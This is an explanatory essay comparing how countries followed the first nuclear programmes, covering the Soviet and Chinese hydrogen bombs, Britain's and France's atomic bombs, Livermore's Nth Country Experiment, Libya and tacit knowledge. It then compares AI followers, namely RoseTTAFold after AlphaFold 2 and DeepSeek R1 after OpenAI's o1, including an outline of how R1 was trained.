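The general idea of using an atomic bomb to start fusion was not a secret. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* notes that the Soviet physicist Yakov Frenkel had suggested it to Kurchatov in September 1945. Fuchs's papers had more effect on how the Soviets organised the work. After the 1948 papers arrived, the government brought in a new group of theorists under Igor Tamm to check whether such a bomb was feasible. The group included Andrei Sakharov, who soon proposed a different design.

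### The Soviet path, 1950–55

Sakharov's bomb, the Layer Cake, put layers of uranium and fusion fuel in a single ball and squeezed them with chemical explosives. The Soviet government ordered work on both the Layer Cake and the Tube on 26 February 1950. Officials had put off the decision until President Truman announced, less than four weeks earlier, that the United States would continue to develop a hydrogen bomb. Nobody in the United States yet knew how to build one, so the announcement revealed only what the Americans intended, but it was enough to start a full Soviet programme.

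Mike was a real demonstration, but Soviet leaders misread it. A month after the test, Beria wrote that the Americans seemed to have tested something like the Layer Cake, and he ordered every effort to finish the Soviet Layer Cake. The designers tested it on 12 August 1953. It was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, and an aircraft could carry it. In November the government ordered a much larger version, which Sakharov had rashly promised. Work on that version diverted the theorists for well over a year. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) explains that a Layer Cake small enough to deliver could hardly exceed one megaton without large amounts of scarce tritium.

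A few people had been thinking about a two-stage bomb. Sakharov had suggested in January 1949 that a separate atomic explosion could compress the Layer Cake, though he didn't know how to arrange it, and from 1952 the physicist Viktor Davidenko kept urging the theorists to find out. On 14 January 1954 Sakharov and Zeldovich sent Khariton a sketch of an atomic bomb and a Layer Cake inside one heavy casing. They expected hot gas from the atomic bomb to compress the Layer Cake. They noted that much of the atomic bomb's energy first appears as radiation, but left this out of their calculation. Their colleagues doubted the scheme would work.

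On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton bomb, code-named Bravo. Goncharov writes that it was "finally clear" to the Soviet designers that an effective method existed and that the Americans had found it. The method couldn't be the Tube, which they had just proved impossible, or a Layer Cake, which could not produce so large an explosion, so that left a two-stage design. They went back over what they knew, and in March and April they realised that radiation could compress the second stage.

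A demonstration helps a follower most when the follower has already ruled out the wrong solutions. When the United States tested Mike in 1952, the explosion was enormous, but the Soviets still had two designs of their own that might have explained it. By March 1954 they had given up one and were losing faith in the other, so news of another enormous explosion led them to the right design.

The Soviets tested their two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955. The designers had halved its yield, to 1.6 megatons, to protect people living nearby. They had found the idea three years after Teller and Ulam and tested it three years after Mike. Their device was already a bomb that an aircraft could drop, partly because they could adapt the Layer Cake as the second stage and were already making its solid fusion fuel.

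### Whether fallout gave the idea away

Hirsch and Mathews argue that the Soviets may have learned the secret from radioactive debris in the air. Highly compressed fuel gives off neutrons at very high density. Heavy nuclei that absorb many of these neutrons turn into elements that don't normally occur in nature. Scientists discovered the elements einsteinium and fermium in debris from the Mike test. A skilled group could in principle have inferred the compression from such elements.

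Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that this had probably happened, though he couldn't prove it. He thought three years was about the time the Soviets would have needed to understand the debris and build a bomb. He also said that British scientists had told him in 1960 that the United States gave them debris from the 1955 Soviet test and that they got the idea from it. According to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*, Carson Mark, who took over from Bethe at Los Alamos, doubted that the Soviets could have deduced how Mike worked from its fallout.

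A Soviet report since released from the archives is strong evidence against the fallout theory. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) describes the first systematic Soviet study of American debris, carried out in the spring of 1954. Soviet scientists had caught only weak traces of Mike, months after the test. In 1954 their aircraft flew 390,000 kilometres with filters over the Soviet Union and China, and still collected far less material than they had hoped. The scientists looked for signs of fusion and for the bombs' ingredients, but not for the new heavy elements that would have revealed strong compression. In February 1955 they concluded that the American bombs were similar to the Layer Cake. This conclusion was misleading, and it came almost a year after their colleagues had the two-stage idea.

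The same report makes it unlikely that the Soviets invented the bomb themselves with some help from Bravo's fallout, a compromise that the historian Mark Kramer suggested at a Harvard meeting (Harvard Gazette, *How'd the Russians get the H-bomb?*, 2009). Flights over the Soviet Union detected nothing unusual until 20 March 1954, and the designers had the idea by the end of April, which left little time to learn from the fallout.

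The occasion for the meeting was *The Nuclear Express*, the source of the claim that Fuchs briefed Qian Sanqiang. In it, Reed and Stillman argue that an unidentified spy at Los Alamos gave away the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and that the words "radiation implosion" would have been enough to do so. Kramer and Holloway found no evidence for such a spy. Holloway found the case for independent invention persuasive, but thought Fuchs's information might have helped inspire it.

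In January 1953 the American physicist John Wheeler lost a top-secret paper on the hydrogen bomb on a train (American Institute of Physics, *How the Nation's Hydrogen Bomb Secrets Disappeared*, 2019). The FBI investigated but never solved the case, according to Gorelik's *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (2020).

The Soviet designers' mistakes are the best evidence that neither a spy nor the lost paper gave them the American design. If they had known it in 1953, the government would hardly have ordered a bigger Layer Cake that November, and Sakharov and Zeldovich would not have left radiation out of their calculation the following January. Wellerstein and Geist add that Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs used the same principle even after they had designed their own. They also point out that the security services never claimed credit for the design,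 though they would have liked to take it from Sakharov, who became a famous dissident.

The Soviets therefore most likely found the idea themselves, prompted by the Bravo test. Herbert York, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, thought it very probable that the Soviet hydrogen bomb would have come "very much later" if the United States had not tested one.

### China's search for the idea

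The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to give China a sample of the Layer Cake but never handed it over. Liu Jie, the minister in charge of the nuclear industry, asked the leader of the visiting Soviet experts how a hydrogen bomb differed from an atomic one and got no satisfactory answer. Zhang reconstructed what the Chinese did next, mostly from participants' memoirs and other Chinese publications. In December 1960, nearly four years before the first Chinese atomic test, Liu and Qian set up a small theory group at a separate institute so that it would not distract the atomic bomb's designers. The physicist Yu Min joined a month later.

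In 1963, after finishing its design for the atomic bomb, the Ninth Institute began to study the Layer Cake as well. It had an incomplete Soviet model, though Zhang could not establish where the model came from. After about a year, Peng Huanwu's group concluded that the Layer Cake could not lead to a hydrogen bomb.

The designers then searched foreign publications for clues. Zhou Guangzhao brought a pile of magazines to a workshop and pointed out that the nuclear missiles in the photographs were long cylinders, while a Layer Cake was a large ball. He inferred that a hydrogen bomb must work on a different principle. A team got special permission to borrow every issue of the New York Times and Pravda since 1945, and read them all. They found one relevant sentence, which credited the hydrogen bomb to a "brilliant idea" of Teller's. It didn't explain the idea, but it gave them some reason to look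 for a new principle rather than enlarge an old design.

In February 1965 Liu's ministry set a target of testing a one-megaton warhead, weighing about a ton, in 1968. The designers tried a scheme like the American Super, but their simulations showed that it would always lose more energy than it produced. Zhang mentions that this scheme might have come from Fuchs, through his alleged meeting with Qian in 1959. Fuchs had earlier given the Soviet Union a similar scheme, which also failed.

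That September Yu Min and more than 50 researchers went to Shanghai to design a more powerful Layer Cake. They spent about 100 days there, running calculations on a computer around the clock. One run gave a yield of three megatons, but they then found that the programmer, Liu Yuqin, had entered 20 times too much fusion fuel. Her error had in effect made the fuel far denser, and her colleagues realised that they needed denser fuel.

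Yu Min had already worked out that the Layer Cake made tritium too slowly, so its fireball lost energy several times faster than it gained it. Better chemical explosives would not compress the fuel enough. Yu compared the forms in which an atomic bomb releases energy, chose one to compress the fuel, and sketched a structure to deliver it to a second stage. On 29 October he explained the idea to a colleague, Cai Shaohui, during an after-dinner walk. Computer calculations confirmed it within days.

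In December the ministry adopted Yu's design as its main plan and kept a large Layer Cake as a backup. Three tests followed.

| Date | Device | Force | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May 1966 | Layer Cake type | 220,000 tons of TNT | To check how the fusion fuel behaved |
| 28 December 1966 | Two-stage device on a tower | 122,000 tons | To test the principle at reduced power |
| 17 June 1967 | Two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | 3.3 million tons | To test the full hydrogen bomb |

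The planners had meant to hold the last test in October 1967. They brought it forward after Peng speculated that France might test a hydrogen bomb that year, and "being ahead of France" became a slogan. China went from its first atomic test to the full test in two years and eight months, faster than any of the four countries that had atomic bombs before it.

That interval makes the work look faster than it was, because the theorists had started in 1960. Zhang says China built the bomb without foreign help. That seems right for the two-stage idea but not for the whole bomb, because Soviet experts had helped design the production line for its fusion fuel in 1958. The story of the programmer's mistake may have been embellished over time. But the long series of failures is hard to explain if the Chinese had a stolen design.

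### France and the spread in times

France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, more than four years before China. It did not test a hydrogen bomb until August 1968, 14 months after China, and reportedly after a British hint about the right approach.

| Country | First atomic test | Two-stage idea | First two-stage test | Years between tests | Months from idea to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
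| United States | July 1945 | March 1951 | November 1952 | 7.3 | 20 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | By April 1954 | November 1955 | 6.2 | 19 |
| China | October 1964 | November 1965 | December 1966 | 2.2 (2.7 to the full bomb) | 14 |
| France | February 1960 | Uncertain | August 1968 | 8.5 | Uncertain |

France took longer than the United States, which had no one to copy. French and Chinese scientists both knew from the start that hydrogen bombs worked, so that knowledge can't explain why France took three times as long as China. Part of the explanation is China's early start on the theory and pressure from Mao, who complained in January 1965 that three more years was too slow. Bethe pointed out that the United States gave France no debris and that the French collected fallout less well than the Americans did, but nothing in Zhang's account suggests that the Chinese got the idea from fallout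 either. Luck probably mattered too, because a single insight can come early or late.

How much the British hint mattered depends on whether the French had already considered the idea. If the hint gave them the idea, then knowing for about seven years that a hydrogen bomb was possible had not been enough for a rich country with excellent physicists to work out how to build one. If it confirmed an idea they had already considered, they had solved the problem and lacked only the confidence to act on it.

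The three countries with known dates each tested a two-stage bomb within 20 months of arriving at the two-stage idea, so the time taken to find the idea delayed the bomb. Making plutonium for the Soviet atomic bomb had taken so long that even a detailed stolen design probably saved only one or two years. The two-stage idea would have fitted in a sentence, but a spy who passed it on in 1951 could have saved the Soviet Union as much as three years, if its fusion fuel had been ready in time.

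All three followers in the table built a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union and China apparently did so without the leader's secret. A demonstration that the bomb is possible therefore seems to be enough for a capable country to succeed if it keeps trying, but it is a poor guide to how long the country will take.

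## Britain, France, Libya and the Livermore design experiment

Soviet designers had detailed papers about the American bomb, but none of them had helped to build it. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked on it in many parts of Los Alamos during the war, and a few of them had been central to the design. If a follower mainly lacks skill that documents can't convey, Britain should have found building a bomb easier than any other country did.

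### Britain's manual from memory

Some of the British scientists solved problems that their American colleagues found hard. James Tuck, who had worked on armour-piercing charges, first suggested the explosive lenses that focus the blast in an implosion bomb. Geoffrey Taylor, an expert on fluid motion, supplied much of the physical intuition about implosion when the theorists' work had become too formal.

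The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration, and the British had agreed to leave their written records behind. When Britain began its own project in 1947, it decided to copy the Nagasaki bomb. Members of the wartime mission helped to write a "working manual" from memory, which they hoped would spare Britain "all the laborious Los Alamos work", according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. This book of essays includes a version of the argument about tacit knowledge that he and Spinardi published in 1995. Fuchs was especially useful because spying had given him an outstanding memory of what Los Alamos had done and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers away with him.

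The mission's members could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but their practical knowledge was patchy because they had not taken part in everything. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not attack. They had to learn how to produce and handle polonium, and to repeat experiments whose numerical results were still in New Mexico. Even the explosive lenses, which they had felt confident about, shrank unevenly in their casts, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

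The British also moved away from the design they had copied. American crews had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it too dangerous for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon, so they planned to finish the assembly in flight. They then worried that a chain reaction might start during this step. In September 1950 William Penney, the project's leader, reluctantly changed the design of the bomb's centre. The team changed it again in mid-1951, to a version that was less tolerant of an uneven implosion, and trials did not show that the implosion would be even enough until the summer of 1952. Britain tested the bomb that October.

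In 1944 British planners expected a post-war research establishment to need fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the atomic programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The project took about five years, longer than the Manhattan Project. Other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled people, and Britain had less to spend on producing plutonium.

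The veterans did save Britain from repeating the most expensive mistakes. They knew from the start that a plutonium gun would fail and that implosion worked. But Britain still had many problems to solve, mostly in manufacturing, and a person who had watched someone else solve one of them at Los Alamos could not necessarily solve it in England.

### France and the example of a smaller power

French scientists had much less inside knowledge. Some had worked on the Manhattan Project, but on producing fissile material rather than on weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no evidence that France tried to copy anyone's bomb.

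France was also slow to start. Many politicians opposed a bomb, and the general feeling was that only a superpower could build one. The American and Soviet tests did not change that feeling, but the British test of 1952 did, and the French government committed itself to nuclear weapons in 1954. Any test shows that a bomb is possible, and a test by a country of similar size also shows that building one doesn't require a superpower's resources. MacKenzie and Spinardi think that China's test in 1964 had the same effect on developing countries.

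In 1955 France opened two research centres, one for the physics and metallurgy of nuclear materials and one for explosives. By 1957 the weapons project employed more than 750 people, not counting those producing plutonium, and the number tripled over the next two years. France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. Like the British, the French spent most of their effort on practical problems.

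### From decision to first test

How long each country took depends heavily on the start date chosen. In the table, the start date is when the government committed to a full effort, and the table also gives another date that a historian could defend.

| Country | Start | Reason for this date | First test | Years | Another possible start | Years from then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Full funding, after three years of half-hearted support | July 1945 | About 3 | October 1941, when Roosevelt gave his first approval | 3.8 |
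| Soviet Union | August 1945 | Edict creating the Special Committee | August 1949 | 4.0 | September 1942, when the government ordered research to resume | 6.9 |
| Britain | 1947 | Start of the national bomb project | October 1952 | 5 to 6 | November 1944, when officials first planned a research establishment | 7.9 |
| France | 1954 | Government commitment | February 1960 | 5 to 6 | 1955, when the two research centres opened | 4 to 5 |
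| China | January 1955 | Decision by Mao and the party secretariat | October 1964 | 9.8 | July 1959, when leaders decided to go on without Soviet help | 5.3 |

China took more than twice as long as the Soviet Union by the main dates, but less time by the alternative dates. The alternative date for China is generous, because its nuclear industry was already half-built by July 1959. The alternative date for the Soviet Union is harsh, because Kurchatov's laboratory was tiny for most of the war. But neither is absurd, so small differences in this table mean very little.

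It is still surprising that Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb. Britain had Los Alamos veterans, including Fuchs, while the Soviet Union had only what Fuchs and the other spies had handed over. France had neither veterans nor stolen designs and took about as long as Britain. On these figures alone, inside knowledge of the American bomb seems to have saved almost no time.

That conclusion is at best unproven, because the countries also differed in budget, industry and political will. Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense, while Penney's team had to compete with other parts of the British government for staff. China had to build much of its industry from nothing and went through a famine during the project. France had capable scientists in 1945, but its government didn't decide to build a bomb for another nine years, and by then physicists had published far more about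 reactors and explosives. With only five countries and at least four important differences between them, nobody can work out the effect of any one difference from the dates.

The totals also include the time each country in the table spent producing fissile material, so they can't show how long designing a weapon would have taken by itself. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this and refuse to give any estimate of the design time. An American laboratory had tried to measure it in the 1960s.

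### Three physicists and a library

In May 1964 the second American weapons laboratory, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, began a secret project to see whether a few capable physicists could design a nuclear weapon from published sources. Intelligence analysts had long wondered which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. After France became the fourth, they spoke of the "Nth country", and Livermore named its project the Nth Country Experiment.

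The first two participants were David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates and worked on the project half-time. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Dobson's research was on radioactive decay, Pipkorn's on solids and Selden's on liquid helium. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) contains the participants' own account and the laboratory's assessment. In the participants' account, Selden recalled that before he joined he had not heard of implosion and knew nothing about explosives except that TNT was one.

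They could read anything unclassified, and their sources included a 1960 National Planning Association report on the spread of nuclear weapons and a large open literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors. They could also ask for calculations and experiments. A committee of Livermore staff acted as the imaginary country's laboratories and sent back the results, which were also supposed to rest only on open sources. Everyone had to communicate in writing so that no expert could give away an answer with "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*).

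The physicists took this seriously. When Selden heard a colleague in the next office draw something on a blackboard and mention detonation, he left the room. They also recorded an odd paperweight on someone's desk but never asked about it in case it was a clue. The rule about writing slowed them down. Early on they put off some requests because they didn't want to look foolish in front of senior weapons scientists, and later they spent a lot of time on the wording.

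The designers in the Livermore experiment were told that their imaginary country could afford only one fissile material. They chose plutonium, which required implosion, although they thought they could have designed a gun-type uranium bomb much sooner. They did so partly because implosion was a more "sophisticated, challenging, and hence appealing problem". F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

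The physicists had a first complete design by December 1965 and submitted the final one a year later, after about three person-years of work. Dobson and Selden thought half a person-year of this had gone into writing the final report, while the later account put all the documentation at almost half the total. On 10 April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test", in which its specialists worked out what the bomb would have done. The committee gave them a small party, with "Welcome to the Club" written on the cake.

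The government has never released the detailed verdict. In the few readable passages of their review, Eby and Germain warned that confidence in the predicted force of the explosion was "unwarranted" because the result was very sensitive to small errors. But the laboratory counted the experiment as a success. Dobson later recalled being told that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima, according to National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. Both judgements can be true, since designers can be right that a bomb will explode but wrong about its force.

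### What the experiment left out

The two physicists in the Livermore experiment built nothing and were no longer students, although the Guardian headlined its 2003 account of the project "How Two Students Built an A-Bomb". The experiment took the supply of plutonium for granted, and under its rules the physicists were to assume that any material could be made into any shape. In Britain, much of the effort had gone into shaping materials, such as making crucibles for molten plutonium and dealing with explosive lenses that shrank in their casts.

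Livermore estimated that a real country would also need a weapons plant with about 400 staff to make five to ten bombs a year. The reactor and processing plants for the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The laboratory expected plutonium production to determine how long the project took, so a stolen design would have saved little or no time.

The participants were also unusually good physicists. The National Security Archive quotes James Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the technical side, as saying that they were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and that not just any three physicists could have done it. They could use Livermore's computers. When they proposed an experiment, experienced people told them what the result would have been, so they never had to get a difficult apparatus to work or decide whether a strange reading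 was an error.

The result applies to designing a bomb on paper in the 1960s. It doesn't show how quickly Khariton's group would have designed one in 1946, when implosion was still secret and most of that literature did not exist. Dobson and Selden said they had two advantages over wartime Los Alamos: they knew a bomb could be built, and they had twenty years of publications. They had no classified documents, but those advantages were enough to replace most of the Los Alamos theorists' work on a basic bomb.

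They were less confident about the hydrogen bomb. They saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing", although they admitted they had once felt much the same about the atomic bomb.

### Libya's purchases

Libya was in nearly the opposite position. It had money, equipment and eventually a weapon design, but few people who could use them.

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, pursued a bomb for about three decades. In 1973 Libya tried to buy 20 electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium from a French company, but the French government blocked the sale, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. In the 1980s a foreign expert, reportedly a former employee of a German firm, began work in Libya on gas centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. When he finished in 1992, Libya still could not produce a working centrifuge.

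Then Libya found a supplier, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who would sell it nearly everything. Khan had learned about centrifuges while working for URENCO, a European enrichment company, and had used that knowledge in Pakistan's bomb programme. From 1997 his secret trading network supplied Libya with centrifuges and parts, and it also provided documents on weapon design. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments, these short cuts did not help much because Libya's scientists and industry could absorb little of the technology. Libya gave up the programme in late 2003 after an agreement with the United States and Britain.

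Libya had bought a bomb design, so it did not have to do the work that the Livermore physicists completed. It had also bought some of the centrifuges for enriching uranium, a task the physicists skipped. It still needed engineers who could install thousands of these delicate machines and keep them running. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used a complete weapons plant if Khan had delivered one. He thinks the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill, and that Khan might well have sold it defective goods.

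The lack of skill had political as well as technical causes. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* blames mismanagement and weak institutions. The political scientist Braut-Hegghammer notes in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* that personal dictators weaken their own state institutions to varying degrees, which affects how well they can run a project this complex. A government that has weakened its ministries and universities can't quickly buy replacements.

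Libya's failure is limited evidence about how much the Khan purchases could have helped, because the country stopped only six years after the first deliveries. Britain had needed five or more years with far better scientists. Libya might have put the equipment to use by 2010 or 2015, though its record before 1997 makes that hard to believe.

Pakistan also received a design. American officials said that China gave it detailed plans for a bomb that had worked in a test, and Dennis cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a report that Pakistan still took several years to master implosion. It succeeded because it had people who could learn from the plans.

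### The argument from tacit knowledge

If weapon-making depends on tacit knowledge, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argue, a follower with only documents has to recreate the skill, and there is no reason in principle why that should be easier than it was the first time. They also argue that if every country stopped designing weapons for about two generations, the skill could die with the last designers, and a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb even if it had all the drawings. They call this "uninvention".

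They begin with Los Alamos, where Robert Serber's introductory lectures in April 1943 already set out the basic idea of the bomb. A year earlier Oppenheimer had thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and much of the extra work was engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple.

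They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer programs left out important physics, and that a prediction within 25 per cent of the measured force counted as pretty good. Experienced people used judgement to decide which results to trust. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a secret textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

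The rest of their case comes from the spread of the bomb. Every later programme we know enough about to judge took longer than the Manhattan Project, even when it had a design to copy. In the United States, Livermore had access to Los Alamos's documents when it opened in 1952, but its first two bombs, in 1953, both failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried an unfamiliar type of bomb, so the failures reflect the risk of a new design as much as a lack of experience.

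Several objections have real force, and MacKenzie and Spinardi raise most of them themselves.

- The designers had a motive. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that only testing can maintain their judgement supported their position. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban also believed in tacit knowledge, as did the laboratories' computer specialists.
- Most of those designers had worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error. Early bombs were bigger and more forgiving, so a beginner would need less judgement.
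- Outside the United States, every country that had tested a bomb by 1995 seems to have succeeded the first time, although North Korea's first test, in 2006, was much weaker than planned. If success depended on skills that only existing designers had, more of these first bombs should have failed.
- A country can get related skills elsewhere. Nuclear power stations teach people to handle uranium and plutonium, and Khariton and Zeldovich, like Tuck, had done wartime work on ordinary explosives.
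- Machines and software now do some work that once took skilled hands. Iraq bought a great deal of such equipment, however, and still struggled for lack of trained people.

The record of first tests is the most damaging of these to a strong version of the argument. Teams in several countries acquired the necessary skill without working beside an experienced designer. But they had large staffs and took several years, as the argument predicts. Each follower therefore seems to need staff and time to develop tacit knowledge, but a country with good engineers can do it.

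How much a lack of tacit knowledge slows a country probably depends on the task. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that three of the four countries that followed the United States to the hydrogen bomb moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than it had. They suggest that tacit knowledge matters less for that step. This fits the Soviet and Chinese cases, in which designers spent years looking for one idea and then tested a hydrogen bomb based on it less than two years after finding it.

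Leaders can lose tacit knowledge too. From 1958 the United States stopped nuclear tests for three years, and some senior designers left. Those who stayed relied more on their computer programs, and one recalled people starting to believe the programs were "absolutely true". When testing resumed, they learned from one explosion that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected many weapons. The laboratories had kept their documents and most of their staff, so a leader that stops work may become less competent without noticing.

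### The countries missing from the table

The table of five countries contains only successes, so it does not show that any government that decides to build a bomb will have one within ten years. Iraq started in the mid-1970s and had no bomb by 1991, and Libya tried for twice as long without getting one. The Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*, a summary of Braut-Hegghammer's research on both countries, observes that many authoritarian leaders want nuclear weapons but few get them.

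This is a selection problem. Historians write most about programmes that worked, because those programmes left tests, veterans and official celebrations. Failed ones are often secret and badly documented, and governments have little reason to publicise them. If researchers study only successes, they can't tell which factors mattered. Suppose every successful country had good engineers and a public demonstration to follow. Researchers might conclude that the demonstration was enough, because the countries that had it but lacked the engineers failed and left little record.

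Including the failures is not simple either, because countries stopped for different reasons. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and war interrupted the programme again in 1991. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) judges that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Counting Iraq as proof that outsiders can't master the technology would therefore be as misleading as leaving it out. Libya is a better example of a country that could not do the work.

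The same problem affects any claim that a demonstration is enough for a "capable" country to succeed, including the one suggested by the hydrogen bomb cases. The Soviet Union and China look capable partly because they succeeded. A fairer test would choose the capable countries beforehand and then see whether they succeeded. Bethe and Seitz's 1946 forecast came close to this, since its list of countries included Sweden and Argentina. Neither has ever built a bomb, though that may reflect their governments' choices more than their scientists' abilities.

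## AlphaFold 2 and OpenAI's o1: repeating a result after seeing it done

AI developers can try to repeat a rival's result within months, and two such attempts left a fairly good record of what the follower knew. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind in London, predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any other, and a university team came close to matching it. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Both followers already had strong programmes, and the leaders had disclosed more than the fact that they had succeeded.

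### What DeepMind told its rivals

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months or years. Every two years, a contest called CASP tests computer predictions against shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the fourteenth contest, in November 2020, by a wide margin. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington came second.

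DeepMind outlined its design at the conference. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, the paper from Baker's laboratory, list five features that they learned of there:

- The network started from the sequences of many related proteins, rather than from statistics that someone had already extracted from them.
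- It used attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of a sequence to one another.
- It had two tracks, one for sequences and one for the distances between amino acids, which repeatedly exchanged information.
- It adjusted the positions of the atoms directly, with a component that gives the same answer however the protein is turned.
- Training corrected every layer of the network according to errors in the final shape.

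This was a published outline, like the Smyth Report, and it left out the exact architecture and the training procedure. In the first version of the paper, posted on 15 June 2021, Baek and colleagues wrote that they had no implementation details, so they tried many ways of passing information around the network. Their two-track version did considerably better than their contest entry, and adding a third track for positions in space improved it again. The result, which they called RoseTTAFold, had taken them six and a half months.

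RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. On the contest's proteins, it scored about 80% on a standard measure of similarity to the true shape, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Baek and colleagues could not tell why. Their chips had too little memory for a larger network, and DeepMind might have used a better architecture or a better measure of error in training. DeepMind had also used days of computing for individual predictions that RoseTTAFold made in minutes.

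Training compute does not obviously explain the gap. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and AlphaFold 2 about twice as many. But the RoseTTAFold estimate appears to assume the chips' ordinary speed. The chips also had special units about four times as fast, and if the team made good use of those, RoseTTAFold could have taken more compute than AlphaFold 2.

For many users, the difference in accuracy mattered less than being able to run the program at all. Crystallographers used RoseTTAFold's predictions to solve four structures they had been unable to solve before, and the laboratory's previous program had not been good enough for that. DeepMind published its full method and code on 15 July 2021. The following year, an academic project called OpenFold used them to train a model from scratch that matched AlphaFold 2. The details DeepMind had held back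 therefore probably explain a good part of RoseTTAFold's lower accuracy, though OpenFold also had an extra year.

John Moult, one of CASP's founders, said of such breakthroughs that "2 years later, everyone is doing it as well if not better", according to a news story that a reader copied into *RoseTTAFold* (2021), a discussion on the Baker laboratory's message board. Both teams had already released their code when he spoke, so he was predicting how soon others catch up once a method has been published, not just shown to work.

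### What o1 showed and what OpenAI hid

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. Earlier models mostly answered at once or after a few lines of working. Before answering, o1 wrote a long chain of thought in which it could try an approach, correct a mistake and start again. On AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, while its previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12%.

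The announcement also gave the general method, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Graphs showed accuracy rising steadily as OpenAI used more compute for this training and as the model spent longer on each problem. A rival could learn from them that the approach worked and kept working at larger scale.

OpenAI withheld the training problems, the rewards, the algorithm and the amount of compute. It published a few complete chains of thought as examples, but users saw only a summary of the reasoning behind their own answers. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest, because anyone who collected the full reasoning could have trained a model to imitate it.

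DeepSeek showed a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1, and released R1 with its weights and a paper on 20 January 2025. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems. In DeepSeek's comparison, it did slightly better than the latest o1 on those problems and a few points worse on graduate-level science questions.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a large model that it had trained to predict text. In a first experiment, called R1-Zero, it gave this model no examples of reasoning at all. The model wrote a group of answers to each mathematics or programming problem, and a program checked which were right. A correct answer earned a reward, with a smaller requirement that the model set out its reasoning in the right format. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

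advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the method needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

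Over thousands of such steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its chains of thought grew longer and it began to check its own work, although nobody had shown it how. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself in four stages:

1. It trained V3-Base on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning. It had obtained these by prompting models for detailed solutions and by having people tidy up R1-Zero's output.
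2. It ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. It then trained V3-Base afresh on all 800,000.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again on a wider range of requests, using other models to judge whether answers were helpful and harmless.

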